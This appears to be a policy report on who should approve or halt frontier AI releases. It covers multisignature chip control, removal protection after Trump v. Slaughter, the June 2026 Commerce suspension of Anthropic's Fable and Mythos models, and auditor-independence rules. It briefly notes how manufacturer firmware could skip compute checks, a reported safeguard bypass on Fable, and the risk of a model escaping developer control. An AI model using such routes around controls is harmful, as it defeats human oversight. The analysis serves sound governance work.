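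A developer that can switch hosts is also more likely to get approval. Suppose that each host would refuse a dangerous model nine times in ten, independently of the others. With one possible host, the model would be approved 10 per cent of the time. If the developer can approach three hosts and needs only one to agree, the chance of approval rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Adding hosts therefore weakens the check, unlike adding approvers who must all agree. To prevent this, a law could make one host's refusal binding on the rest, but each host could then block a competitor's model everywhere. The law could instead require a host that refuses to send its reasons to the regulator and to any other host the developer approaches. Those hosts could still accept the model, but they could not claim to be unaware of the earlier refusal and the reasons for it.

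### What refusing would cost

A host that refuses a model loses the fees its customers would have paid to use it. If the host owns shares in the developer, those shares also lose value. Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when OpenAI restructured, so a refusal that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost Microsoft about $13.5 billion, not counting lost fees. A host that refuses also risks losing the developer's next cloud contract to another host.

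A host also takes a risk by approving a model, because if the model then causes harm, the host might face lawsuits and lose other customers. These losses are uncertain and the developer would share them, whereas the loss from refusing is immediate and nobody compensates the host for it. I can't see a commercial reason for a host to refuse in a doubtful case, though it might refuse in an obvious one.

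Existing contracts could weaken a host's financial incentive to approve. If a developer has committed to buying a fixed amount of computing, the host gets paid even if one model stays unreleased, and the developer would use the machines for something else. A law could also forbid developers from ending a contract because the host refused approval in good faith. It could not easily protect the value of the host's shares in the developer, so a host with a large stake would need to either sell it or leave the decision to someone else.

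A cloud host that competes with the developer raises the opposite worry, because it may gain by refusing. This is one form of the general objection that every veto gives its holder power, and a list of permitted grounds for refusal would help address it. If the host wants a delay of a length between what the developer and the other approvers want, its veto adds nothing, by the absorption rule.

### Training that needs several signatures

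The Deployment Safety Board failed in India because Microsoft could run the model without anyone's permission. Some researchers would like to make that technically impossible through multisignature control. In this scheme, which Sastry and colleagues discuss, chips cannot start a large training run without several signatures.

1. Each approver creates two linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot forge one.
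2. The chips store the public keys and the approval rule, for example that all four approvers must sign, or any three.
3. The developer writes a description of the run. This would state the code, the chips, the maximum amount of computing and an expiry date. A standard calculation turns it into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
4. Each approver examines the plan and, if it agrees, signs the fingerprint with its private key.
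5. Before starting, the chips check the signatures, confirm that the work they have received matches the fingerprint, and confirm that nobody has used this permission before.
6. The chips count the computing as they go and stop when they reach the limit.

Signed approvals leave a record of who agreed, unlike the 1979 scheme for splitting a secret. They could also let approvers stop a run after it has started. If a run needs 10²⁶ operations, the approvers might sign for a tenth of that at a time. An approver that became worried halfway through could refuse to sign the next part, and the run would stop after at most another 10²⁵ operations, or about $100 million of further training on a run that costs $1 billion.

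In April 2026 Ansari rated the feasibility of multisignature control "speculative", the lowest of four ratings, and wrote that "No prototype exists". The basic cryptography is already in daily use, but nobody has settled who would choose the key holders and look after the keys, what should happen when a key holder does not respond, or how much delay the checks would add. The delay is an engineering problem. When a key holder does not respond, a chip must treat the silence as either consent or refusal, which is the same choice that the drafters of the 1938 drug statute faced.

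The chips would also need new parts. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, already has a protected area that lets an outsider verify which software it is running, but the version Ansari discusses works for only one chip at a time, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands together. Three designs for counting computation on the chip are under discussion.

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
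|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks spread over the chip | An attacker has to defeat many of them | Each block is physically exposed |
| One guard processor in a sealed case | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure; may slow the chip |
| Counters that chips already have | Cheapest and soonest | Software built into the chip can reach them, so they resist attackers poorly |

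The security blocks would take up little room on a chip. One proposal puts 10,000 blocks on each chip and uses up to 40,000 transistors per block. That makes up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Time is the greater constraint. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. On that estimate, work that started at the end of 2026 would finish between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

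### Many keys and one owner

Even if engineers solve all these problems and the board, the evaluator, the host and the regulator each hold a key, the chips can verify only that four different keys have signed, not that four parties decided independently. The Northern Bank's two keyholders also had separate keys, but they did not act independently. An evaluator that is afraid to refuse will sign, and so will a board whose members expect the staff to walk out if they don't. If the approvers all store their private keys with one cloud host, that host or an intruder in its systems may be able to sign for everyone.

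A chip's manufacturer could bypass the rule even more directly. Firmware, the basic software inside a chip, performs the check in step 5, and chips normally accept new firmware if the manufacturer has signed it. The manufacturer could therefore issue an update that skips the check or reports less computing than the chip has done, without needing any of the approvers' keys.

If each of three key holders has a 5 per cent chance of signing when it should not, independently of the others, all three will do so about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). If there is also a 1 per cent chance that someone misuses the manufacturer's key, the rule fails about once in 100 cases. Nearly all of that risk comes from the manufacturer's key, which the rule does not mention, so adding a fourth or fifth approver would make almost no difference.

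Chip manufacturers also have a stake in AI developers. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and are also its cloud hosts, renting it AI chips they design themselves. Google competes with Anthropic too. If Google held the host's key for a run on its own chips, its signature would add little, because Google might be able to start the run without signing.

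Some of these problems can be fixed. The chips could reject new firmware unless the approvers had also signed it, so the manufacturer would need the same consent as the developer. This would have to begin at the factory, because the manufacturer installs the first version. Some designers recommend open designs for the security parts, so that outsiders could inspect them for backdoors. Inspectors could also check random chips from data centres for tampering. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is hardware that shows when someone has interfered with it, since nobody can build unbreakable hardware. A determined manufacturer or host could still start a forbidden run, but the other approvers would have a good chance of finding out.

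## Government bodies that answer to the same executive

A drafter who distrusts investors and cloud hosts might give more of the approvals to government. The four-approver case has one regulator, but a law could also require consent from a second agency, such as an intelligence service that knows about threats the regulator cannot see. In the United States, most such agencies work under the president. If one person can direct or dismiss the heads of both agencies, the second agency may bring more knowledge to the decision, but its approval may not be independent of the first's.

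Two agencies that answer to the same president might still act separately in routine cases. They employ different specialists and hold different information, and a president has no time to follow every technical review. But if the president ordered them to approve a model, the order would act as a shared cause of error, and a third agency would receive it too. Presidents are also most likely to intervene over the largest companies and the most capable models, so their orders could affect the releases that matter most.

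A president can stop a model even more easily, because when every agency must agree, one refusal is enough. Adding agencies under the same president therefore guards against the agencies' mistakes and the developer's recklessness, but does not restrain the president.

### Removal protection and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to limit this control through removal protection, a rule that lets a president dismiss an official only for certain reasons. The best-known example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, who served seven-year terms. The president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so disagreeing with the president was not grounds for removal. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

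President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the three faults. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection itself was unconstitutional, and they overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

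Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. He relied partly on Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that the power of removal preserved a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the president, and from the president to the public. This is consistent with *The Federalist 51*, where Madison wanted the branches of government to be independent of one another, because the chain he described to Congress runs within a single branch. On his view, a court and an agency are separate checks, but two agencies under one president are not.

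Roberts also defended the arrangement on its merits. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that an executive with several heads "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The argument for having one AI regulator whom voters can blame is much the same. He added that agencies free of the president's control often become more subservient to Congress. Removal protection could therefore replace one superior with another, although Congress, unlike a president, is often divided.

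Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, called the decision "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The dissenters pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The majority's rule is now the law for anyone designing an American approver, although the history is open to argument.

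### What protection Congress can still offer

The FTC lost its removal protection because it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies on behalf of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies a broader test in the majority opinion, under which an agency exercises executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A regulator that could forbid a company from releasing a model would almost certainly meet this test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, is an obvious model for an AI regulator. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the dissenters thought it was among the agencies whose protections were now in doubt.

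The majority contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had treated as an aid to Congress in making laws. It did not say that every federal body exercises executive power. An office that only tested models and published the results might therefore still have a head whom the president could not dismiss at will. This would be awkward for a drafter, because Congress might be able to protect the head of a body that only advises, but not the head of one that approves training or deployment.

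The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, may be an exception. Accounts differ on how far *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, settled this. The Congressional Research Service reads it as upholding the protection of the bank's governors. Texas Public Radio reports only that Lisa Cook, a governor, can keep her post until the lower courts finish her case, and the National Law Review considers the constitutional question still open. In *Slaughter* the Court tied the possible exception to the history of two early national banks that presidents did not fully control, and a new AI regulator could hardly claim such a history.

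Congress can also make appointments depend on the Senate's consent, forbid an agency to act without a minimum number of members, or require more than a bare majority for a decision. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to approve a release. At least one member of the other party would have to agree. If the president dismissed both members from the other party, as happened at the FTC, the remaining three could not approve a release until the Senate confirmed someone new.

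This works only if the law requires four votes, rather than four fifths of the members in office. Otherwise, a president could dismiss two members and the remaining three could approve a model. The law must also treat the absence of a decision as a refusal. If a model could go on sale whenever the commission missed a deadline, a president could release it by dismissing enough members to stop the commission from meeting. Even with both provisions, a president could block the models of a disliked developer by dismissing two members.

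Congress could also take back powers that it gave to agencies when it believed they would be independent. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, observed that a president would probably veto such a law, so Congress might need two thirds of each house to override the veto.

### How one department switched off two models

The most important example of the US government stopping a frontier model began on 12 June 2026, two and a half weeks before the *Slaughter* decision, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model. Anthropic had sold Fable to the public with extra safeguards and limited Mythos to selected customers.

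Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

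The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

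The warning that led to the letter came from another company, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the company was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts. A host can evidently report on a model even if it would lose money by refusing to run it. But Amazon also develops its own models, so its report is not clear proof that a host will act against its financial interests.

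The two sides disagreed about what the researchers had found. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no written evidence. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find.

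Anthropic said that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the officials who received the later warning had not taken part in those tests. So one part of the government tested the safeguards and another stopped the model. The part that ran the tests had no vote on the release and, as far as anyone has reported, none on the suspension.

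### Whether the law allowed it

Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on new technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground does not easily explain why the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

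A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

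Commerce could answer that foreign users might copy a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules treat ordinary software differently. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model through its answers probably shouldn't make access to it a controlled export.

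Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible. He noted that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they helped to build tools for cyberattacks. But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to block such answers, which the two sides disputed.

The letter could take effect before anyone resolved these doubts. Commerce did not need to hold a hearing, publish a draft or seek a judge's approval first.

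### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, these partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models.

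Sexton complains that the administration never explained this decision or described what had made the models safe. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, to assign research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is.

These promises may simply have been sensible. But Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could have spoiled the sale. A company in that position has strong reasons to please the department that can stop its models. Sastry and colleagues had warned that a body with a veto could use it to get other things. Nothing published proves that Commerce did so, but outsiders had no way to check.

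No published account mentions another body whose agreement Commerce needed. The same secretary imposed, relaxed and lifted the controls, and the president could overrule him at any point. According to Gizmodo, Trump himself refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. The export bureau, the secretary and the White House were not three independent approvers, because they belong to one chain of command.

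The decision may still have been right. If Sacks was right about the danger, it was valuable to have an official who could act within hours, and a rule requiring three signatures might have left a working cyber weapon online for days. But outsiders could not have told this decision from one made for a bad reason. The Defense Department had quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year over the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the suspension. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. If a body independent of the executive had had a say in the decision, it could at least have asked why the government was treating this model differently.

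### Voluntary rules with compulsion in reserve

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the executive order that disclaims mandatory licensing, which seemed to rule out anything of the kind. MeriTalk reports that under the order's voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

Commerce's action did not formally contradict the order, because the disclaimer concerned the new framework and Commerce was using older export law. But a developer that relied on the order would have badly misjudged what the government could do to it. The order also does little to bind later presidents. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* notes that Trump had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office.

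The suspension probably made voluntary cooperation with the government less voluntary. On 26 June, while Fable was still switched off, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step. The request was not formally binding, but the developer had just seen a competitor's model suspended. A body with no veto under one set of rules can act like an approver if another set gives it the power to halt.

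The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary too. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six leading technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed it and that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The Accord has no legal force, so it gives neither the auditor nor the overseer a right to refuse a release. The overseer would be another official chosen by the president.

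### Who must agree under the federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several statutes to replace this improvisation. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, comes closest to requiring approval before release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.

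The agency would have 30 days, extendable to 60. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Three government bodies are involved, but the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and Defense and Commerce both answer to the president. A president who wanted a model released could tell the NSA to recommend nothing or let the deadline pass. Letting the deadline pass would be easier because no official would have to sign a statement that the model was safe. A president who wanted to punish a developer could press for recommendations that were expensive to carry out.

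Because of the deadline, safety also depends on the agency's staffing. If the NSA caught nine in ten of the dangerous models it reviewed but finished only seven in ten reviews within 60 days, it would stop 63 per cent of dangerous models. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of only $15 million, which Sexton considers far too little for systematic testing, so unfinished reviews are a realistic worry if the NSA gets no extra staff. A developer might also gain by answering questions slowly, unless the 60 days began only once its file was complete.

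Anthropic's draft bill would require Commerce and a federal judge to agree to a halt, but would not require any outside body to agree to a release. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that evaluators would register with Commerce, and that the danger justifying a halt must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

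The table compares these two proposals with the suspension in June and with other measures. It covers only rules made by the federal government.

| Measure | Status in mid-November 2026 | Agreement needed for a release | Who can stop a model already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | In force, voluntary | None outside the developer | Nobody under the order |
| Export-control letter of 12 June | Withdrawn | Commerce, for any foreign user | Commerce |
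| American AI Security Act | Bill in committee | NSA, unless the government misses its deadline | Major changes to a model need a new review |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | None outside the developer | Commerce, by emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Sponsor plans to press for it in the next Congress | None outside the developer | Homeland Security, after certain catastrophes |
| Anthropic's draft | Shared with members of Congress | None outside the developer | Commerce and a federal judge together |

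Only Anthropic's draft requires two bodies without a shared superior to agree to a halt, since no president can dismiss a federal judge. But the judge's independence protects the developer. Suppose Commerce, acting alone, would halt 80 per cent of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10 per cent of harmless ones. If a judge made errors at the same rates, independently of Commerce, requiring both to agree would reduce these figures to 64 per cent and 1 per cent. In practice the judge would depend on Commerce for much of the evidence, so more than 1 per cent of harmless models would still be halted.

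Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which error one fears more. After June, it is easy to see why Anthropic fears the 10 per cent. Under its draft bill, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that Fable posed an imminent risk of damage or casualties above the bill's thresholds. The few minor flaws Anthropic described could not have met that standard, but the cyber weapon Sacks described might have. In either case, a judge outside the administration would have compared the two accounts.

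The draft also removes some existing checks. It bars any other federal department or officer from suspending the development, release or internal use of a model, and it overrides some state laws, including some in California. If Commerce chose not to act, the judge would never hear the case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill.

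Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could suspend a model without first going to a judge if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. This would better protect the public against a sudden danger but leave developers more exposed to a secretary acting on the president's instructions. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. He wants a mandatory review, but recognises that if a federal agency had this power, future presidents could use it against companies they disliked.

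None of these bills had become law when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveyed them on 18 November. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even if the next Congress is more eager to limit the president's control over models, as Levinson and Pildes's reasoning suggests, he could veto any bill it passed.

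The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill that Asterisk recommends, offers a possible fix for the NSA's deadline. Under the bill, a worker who complains of retaliation can go to federal court if the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, so an official cannot keep control of the case by stalling. A similar rule could send an overdue model review to a judge instead of releasing the model automatically. A president could then no longer get a model released just by waiting, though the judge would have no laboratory to test the model and would need an expert who did not work for the developer or the NSA.

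### Courts, Congress and the states

Some bodies outside the federal executive already have some influence over releases, though few can stop one. Courts are the hardest for a president to control, but they can act only when someone brings a case. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government over the suspension. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled it would seek an injunction. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the judge had little time to act.

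That suit challenged a halt, but a release is harder to challenge. A judge needs a legal duty to enforce, and no federal statute specifies what a developer must prove about a frontier model before selling it. A licensing law would therefore strengthen the courts as well as the regulator, provided it let people other than the developer sue.

Congress can hold hearings, withhold funding and reject nominees. It could block a model against the president's wishes only by passing a law and overriding his veto. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced development by law until a new federal safety agency existed. The pause would not depend on any official's judgement, but the president could probably dismiss the head of the agency that ended it.

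Congress also lacks its own technical experts and depends on lobbyists, the executive and a small number of outsiders. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it cut off the funding in 1995. The magazine Asterisk proposes reviving something similar, and also funding technical help for state attorneys general and courts. With its own experts, Congress could judge the executive's decisions without relying on the executive's evidence. But the magazine wants to base the help for the states at the FTC. Since *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the FTC's leaders as easily as the secretary of commerce, so an office inside Congress would be safer.

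States elect their own officials. Californians choose their attorney general separately from the governor, and the president cannot dismiss him. His November suit against OpenAI is therefore a check independent of the president, which action by a second federal agency would not be. However, he sued only after the 80 incidents the suit describes, and a judge will decide their legal consequences. California can sue over how OpenAI handles its models, but it cannot refuse consent to the next one. It could order an emergency halt only if legislators adopted the power that the governor's administration has proposed.

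A state's independence also has limits. Congress can override state law, as Anthropic's draft would in part, and Asterisk notes that the administration has tried to make federal infrastructure money depend on how states regulate AI. A state attorney general can refuse an instruction from Washington but must obey a valid federal statute. Spreading authority this way also has drawbacks, because states may write clumsy rules or slow down useful federal efforts.

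### European and British bodies

Outside the United States, the European Union has the strongest power to halt a model. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose members are not appointed by the American president. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and, where necessary, ask the developer to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

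The Commission can order a model withdrawn, but a developer does not need the AI Office's consent before releasing one. A developer could also comply with a withdrawal order by leaving Europe and still sell the model everywhere else, though the order remains a serious threat to a company with many European customers. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which tests models, makes the decisions and issues the fines, so the two are not separate approvers, just as an American bureau and its department are not.

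Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share, and it can warn its own government or publish what it finds, but it has no vote on whether a model is launched. Its work on Fable's safeguards before the launch gave Anthropic useful information. The US Commerce Department's letter then covered all foreign nationals, which on its terms included the Institute's British staff. The American president could not dismiss them, but his administration could cut off their access to a model they had already tested.

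## How to assess whether approvers are independent

Checking only for ties between an approver and the developer would miss the American government's leverage over Britain's AI Security Institute. Drafters can start with the written rules, which are the easiest to check, but they also need to know how each approver behaves and who could pressure several approvers at once.

### What the written rules require

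The current rules on independence are for auditors and evaluators without a veto, but a law requiring several approvals could borrow them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on what the company says. At the fourth, auditors should be able to detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. The independence rules become stricter at each level, and the fourth requires several audit teams with "no shared dependencies". The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would have to follow these rules themselves.

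Illinois has gone furthest in law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the rules for the state's yearly audits. California passed two laws in September 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The second, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register.

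The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require yearly audits of large developers. The very largest would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in committee.

| Text | Payment | Ownership and other ties | Staff moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Never tied to results; from level 3, not from the developer | Lead auditor holds no direct shares in the developer | Cooling-off periods from level 2 |
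| Illinois SB 315 | Developer may pay, but not according to results | Neither side may have a "financial interest in the other party" | No ban, but the report must list conflicts of interest |
| California SB 813 | Market rates, not tied to results | "no operational or management dependence" on the developer | No specific rule |
| California AB 1405 | "Reasonable compensation" | No interest likely to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work | No job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for some former employees |
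| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Verification organisations must report their funding | Independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" | Left to later regulations |

Illinois and California both let a developer pay the body that checks it. Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, forbids payment by results and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. They consider this insufficient because evaluators can still hope for future work or access. From their third level upward, the money must come from someone other than the developer. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose might meet that condition, but if it paid every team, they would all depend on it, and the fourth level forbids shared dependencies.

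In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same would need at least ten to keep each at 10 per cent, or seven to keep each below 15. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so an evaluator with no other customers would have to assess most or all of them. A fault in its methods could then affect most American frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could also take on other kinds of client.

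California weakened the test of financial independence in SB 813. An earlier version ruled out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company under assessment, which closely resembles the definition of an independent evaluator in the European Union's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The final version removes "financial" from that list and instead tests whether the organisation ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. An evaluator with a single paying client might therefore qualify, if the agency's criteria allow it. The European code is stricter about money but has an exception for developers that search early and cannot find a qualified outside evaluator.

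The Illinois rule on ownership can also miss a common investor. It covers the auditor's interest in the developer and the developer's interest in the auditor, but one investor could own a large part of both without either having an interest in the other. AB 1405 is broader, since it bars any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. A regulator could apply that to a common investor, but would have to argue that the shared ownership meets this test.

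AB 1405's restrictions on staff moves also became weaker. An earlier version, which CalMatters reproduces below the final one, barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could join the developer as soon as their work on it ends. The law is stricter about moves in the other direction, requiring anyone who had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit to wait 12 months before auditing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting scarce experts work on a narrow technical question soon after leaving a developer, but not lead the audit.

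### Access and publication

The Illinois auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may first remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The copies it sends to state officials may omit the same information, so the officials may be unable to tell whether the developer removed too much.

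Under AB 1405, the auditor reports to the developer, and neither has to publish the report. The report must list any material gaps in the auditor's access. The FRONTIER Act would give verification organisations access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as in financial auditing. An approver following this rule would refuse to authorise the model.

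The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and values its "methodological independence". This falls short of full independence, because an assessor can use its own methods and still depend on the developer for its income.

Most of these rules are meant to remove reasons for leniency. The FRONTIER Act would also give verification organisations a reason to be rigorous. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would encourage it to put problems in writing, but it might also list every conceivable danger to protect itself, which would make the serious warnings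 harder to find.

An under secretary appointed by the secretary of commerce would grant and revoke these licences. An evaluator could therefore become less dependent on developers but more dependent on the administration. As a partial safeguard, the bill would have the head of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report every year on the evaluators' independence from the AI industry, but not from the Commerce Department.

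### Older rules for auditors and inspectors

American financial auditing has had most of these rules since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of Enron. The client still pays, but a committee of its independent directors, rather than the managers under scrutiny, hires the auditor. The partner in charge must hand the client to another partner after five years. The auditor may not sell the client bookkeeping or several other services. If a member of the audit team leaves for a senior financial post at the client, the firm may have to stop auditing that client for a time.

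The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. California's agency will be able to investigate complaints against registered auditors and remove them. Investigating complaints is a weaker check than routine inspection, because someone has to notice the fault first.

ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, takes a different approach. Its 2012 edition distinguishes three types of body and accepts that all of them may do useful work:

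| Type | Relationship to what it inspects | Closest example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | An outside body with no part in designing, making, supplying, owning or using it | An evaluator that only evaluates |
| B | A separate unit that inspects only for its own parent organisation | A developer's internal safety testers |
| C | Part of an organisation that also designs, supplies or uses such items, with safeguards between the two kinds of work | A cloud host that tests models it runs |

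Goodfire would probably have difficulty qualifying as type A because it helps OpenAI improve its models as well as study them. So would an evaluator that shared an owner with the developer, unless that owner could not influence the results. The standard is therefore stricter about a common investor than the Illinois law is. A drafter could use the types to decide which bodies get a veto, for example by accepting advice from all three types but requiring approval from at least two type A bodies. But two type A bodies may have the same funder, because the standard applies to each body separately.

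### Whether formal rules predict behaviour

Political scientists have studied the same problem in government regulators. The best-known measure of regulators' formal independence is an index that Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2002 and later applied to 17 European countries and seven sectors. It has 21 questions in five groups, which cover the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the index is the average of the five group averages.

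One question is how the agency's head can lose the job. The score is 1 if dismissal is impossible, 0.67 if it is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if whoever made the appointment can dismiss the head at will. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Federal Trade Commission's score on this question would fall from 0.67 to 0, both for its chair and for its other commissioners. But this is only one of six questions in each of those two groups, so the overall index would fall by less than 0.05:

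2 × (0.67 / 6) / 5 = 0.045

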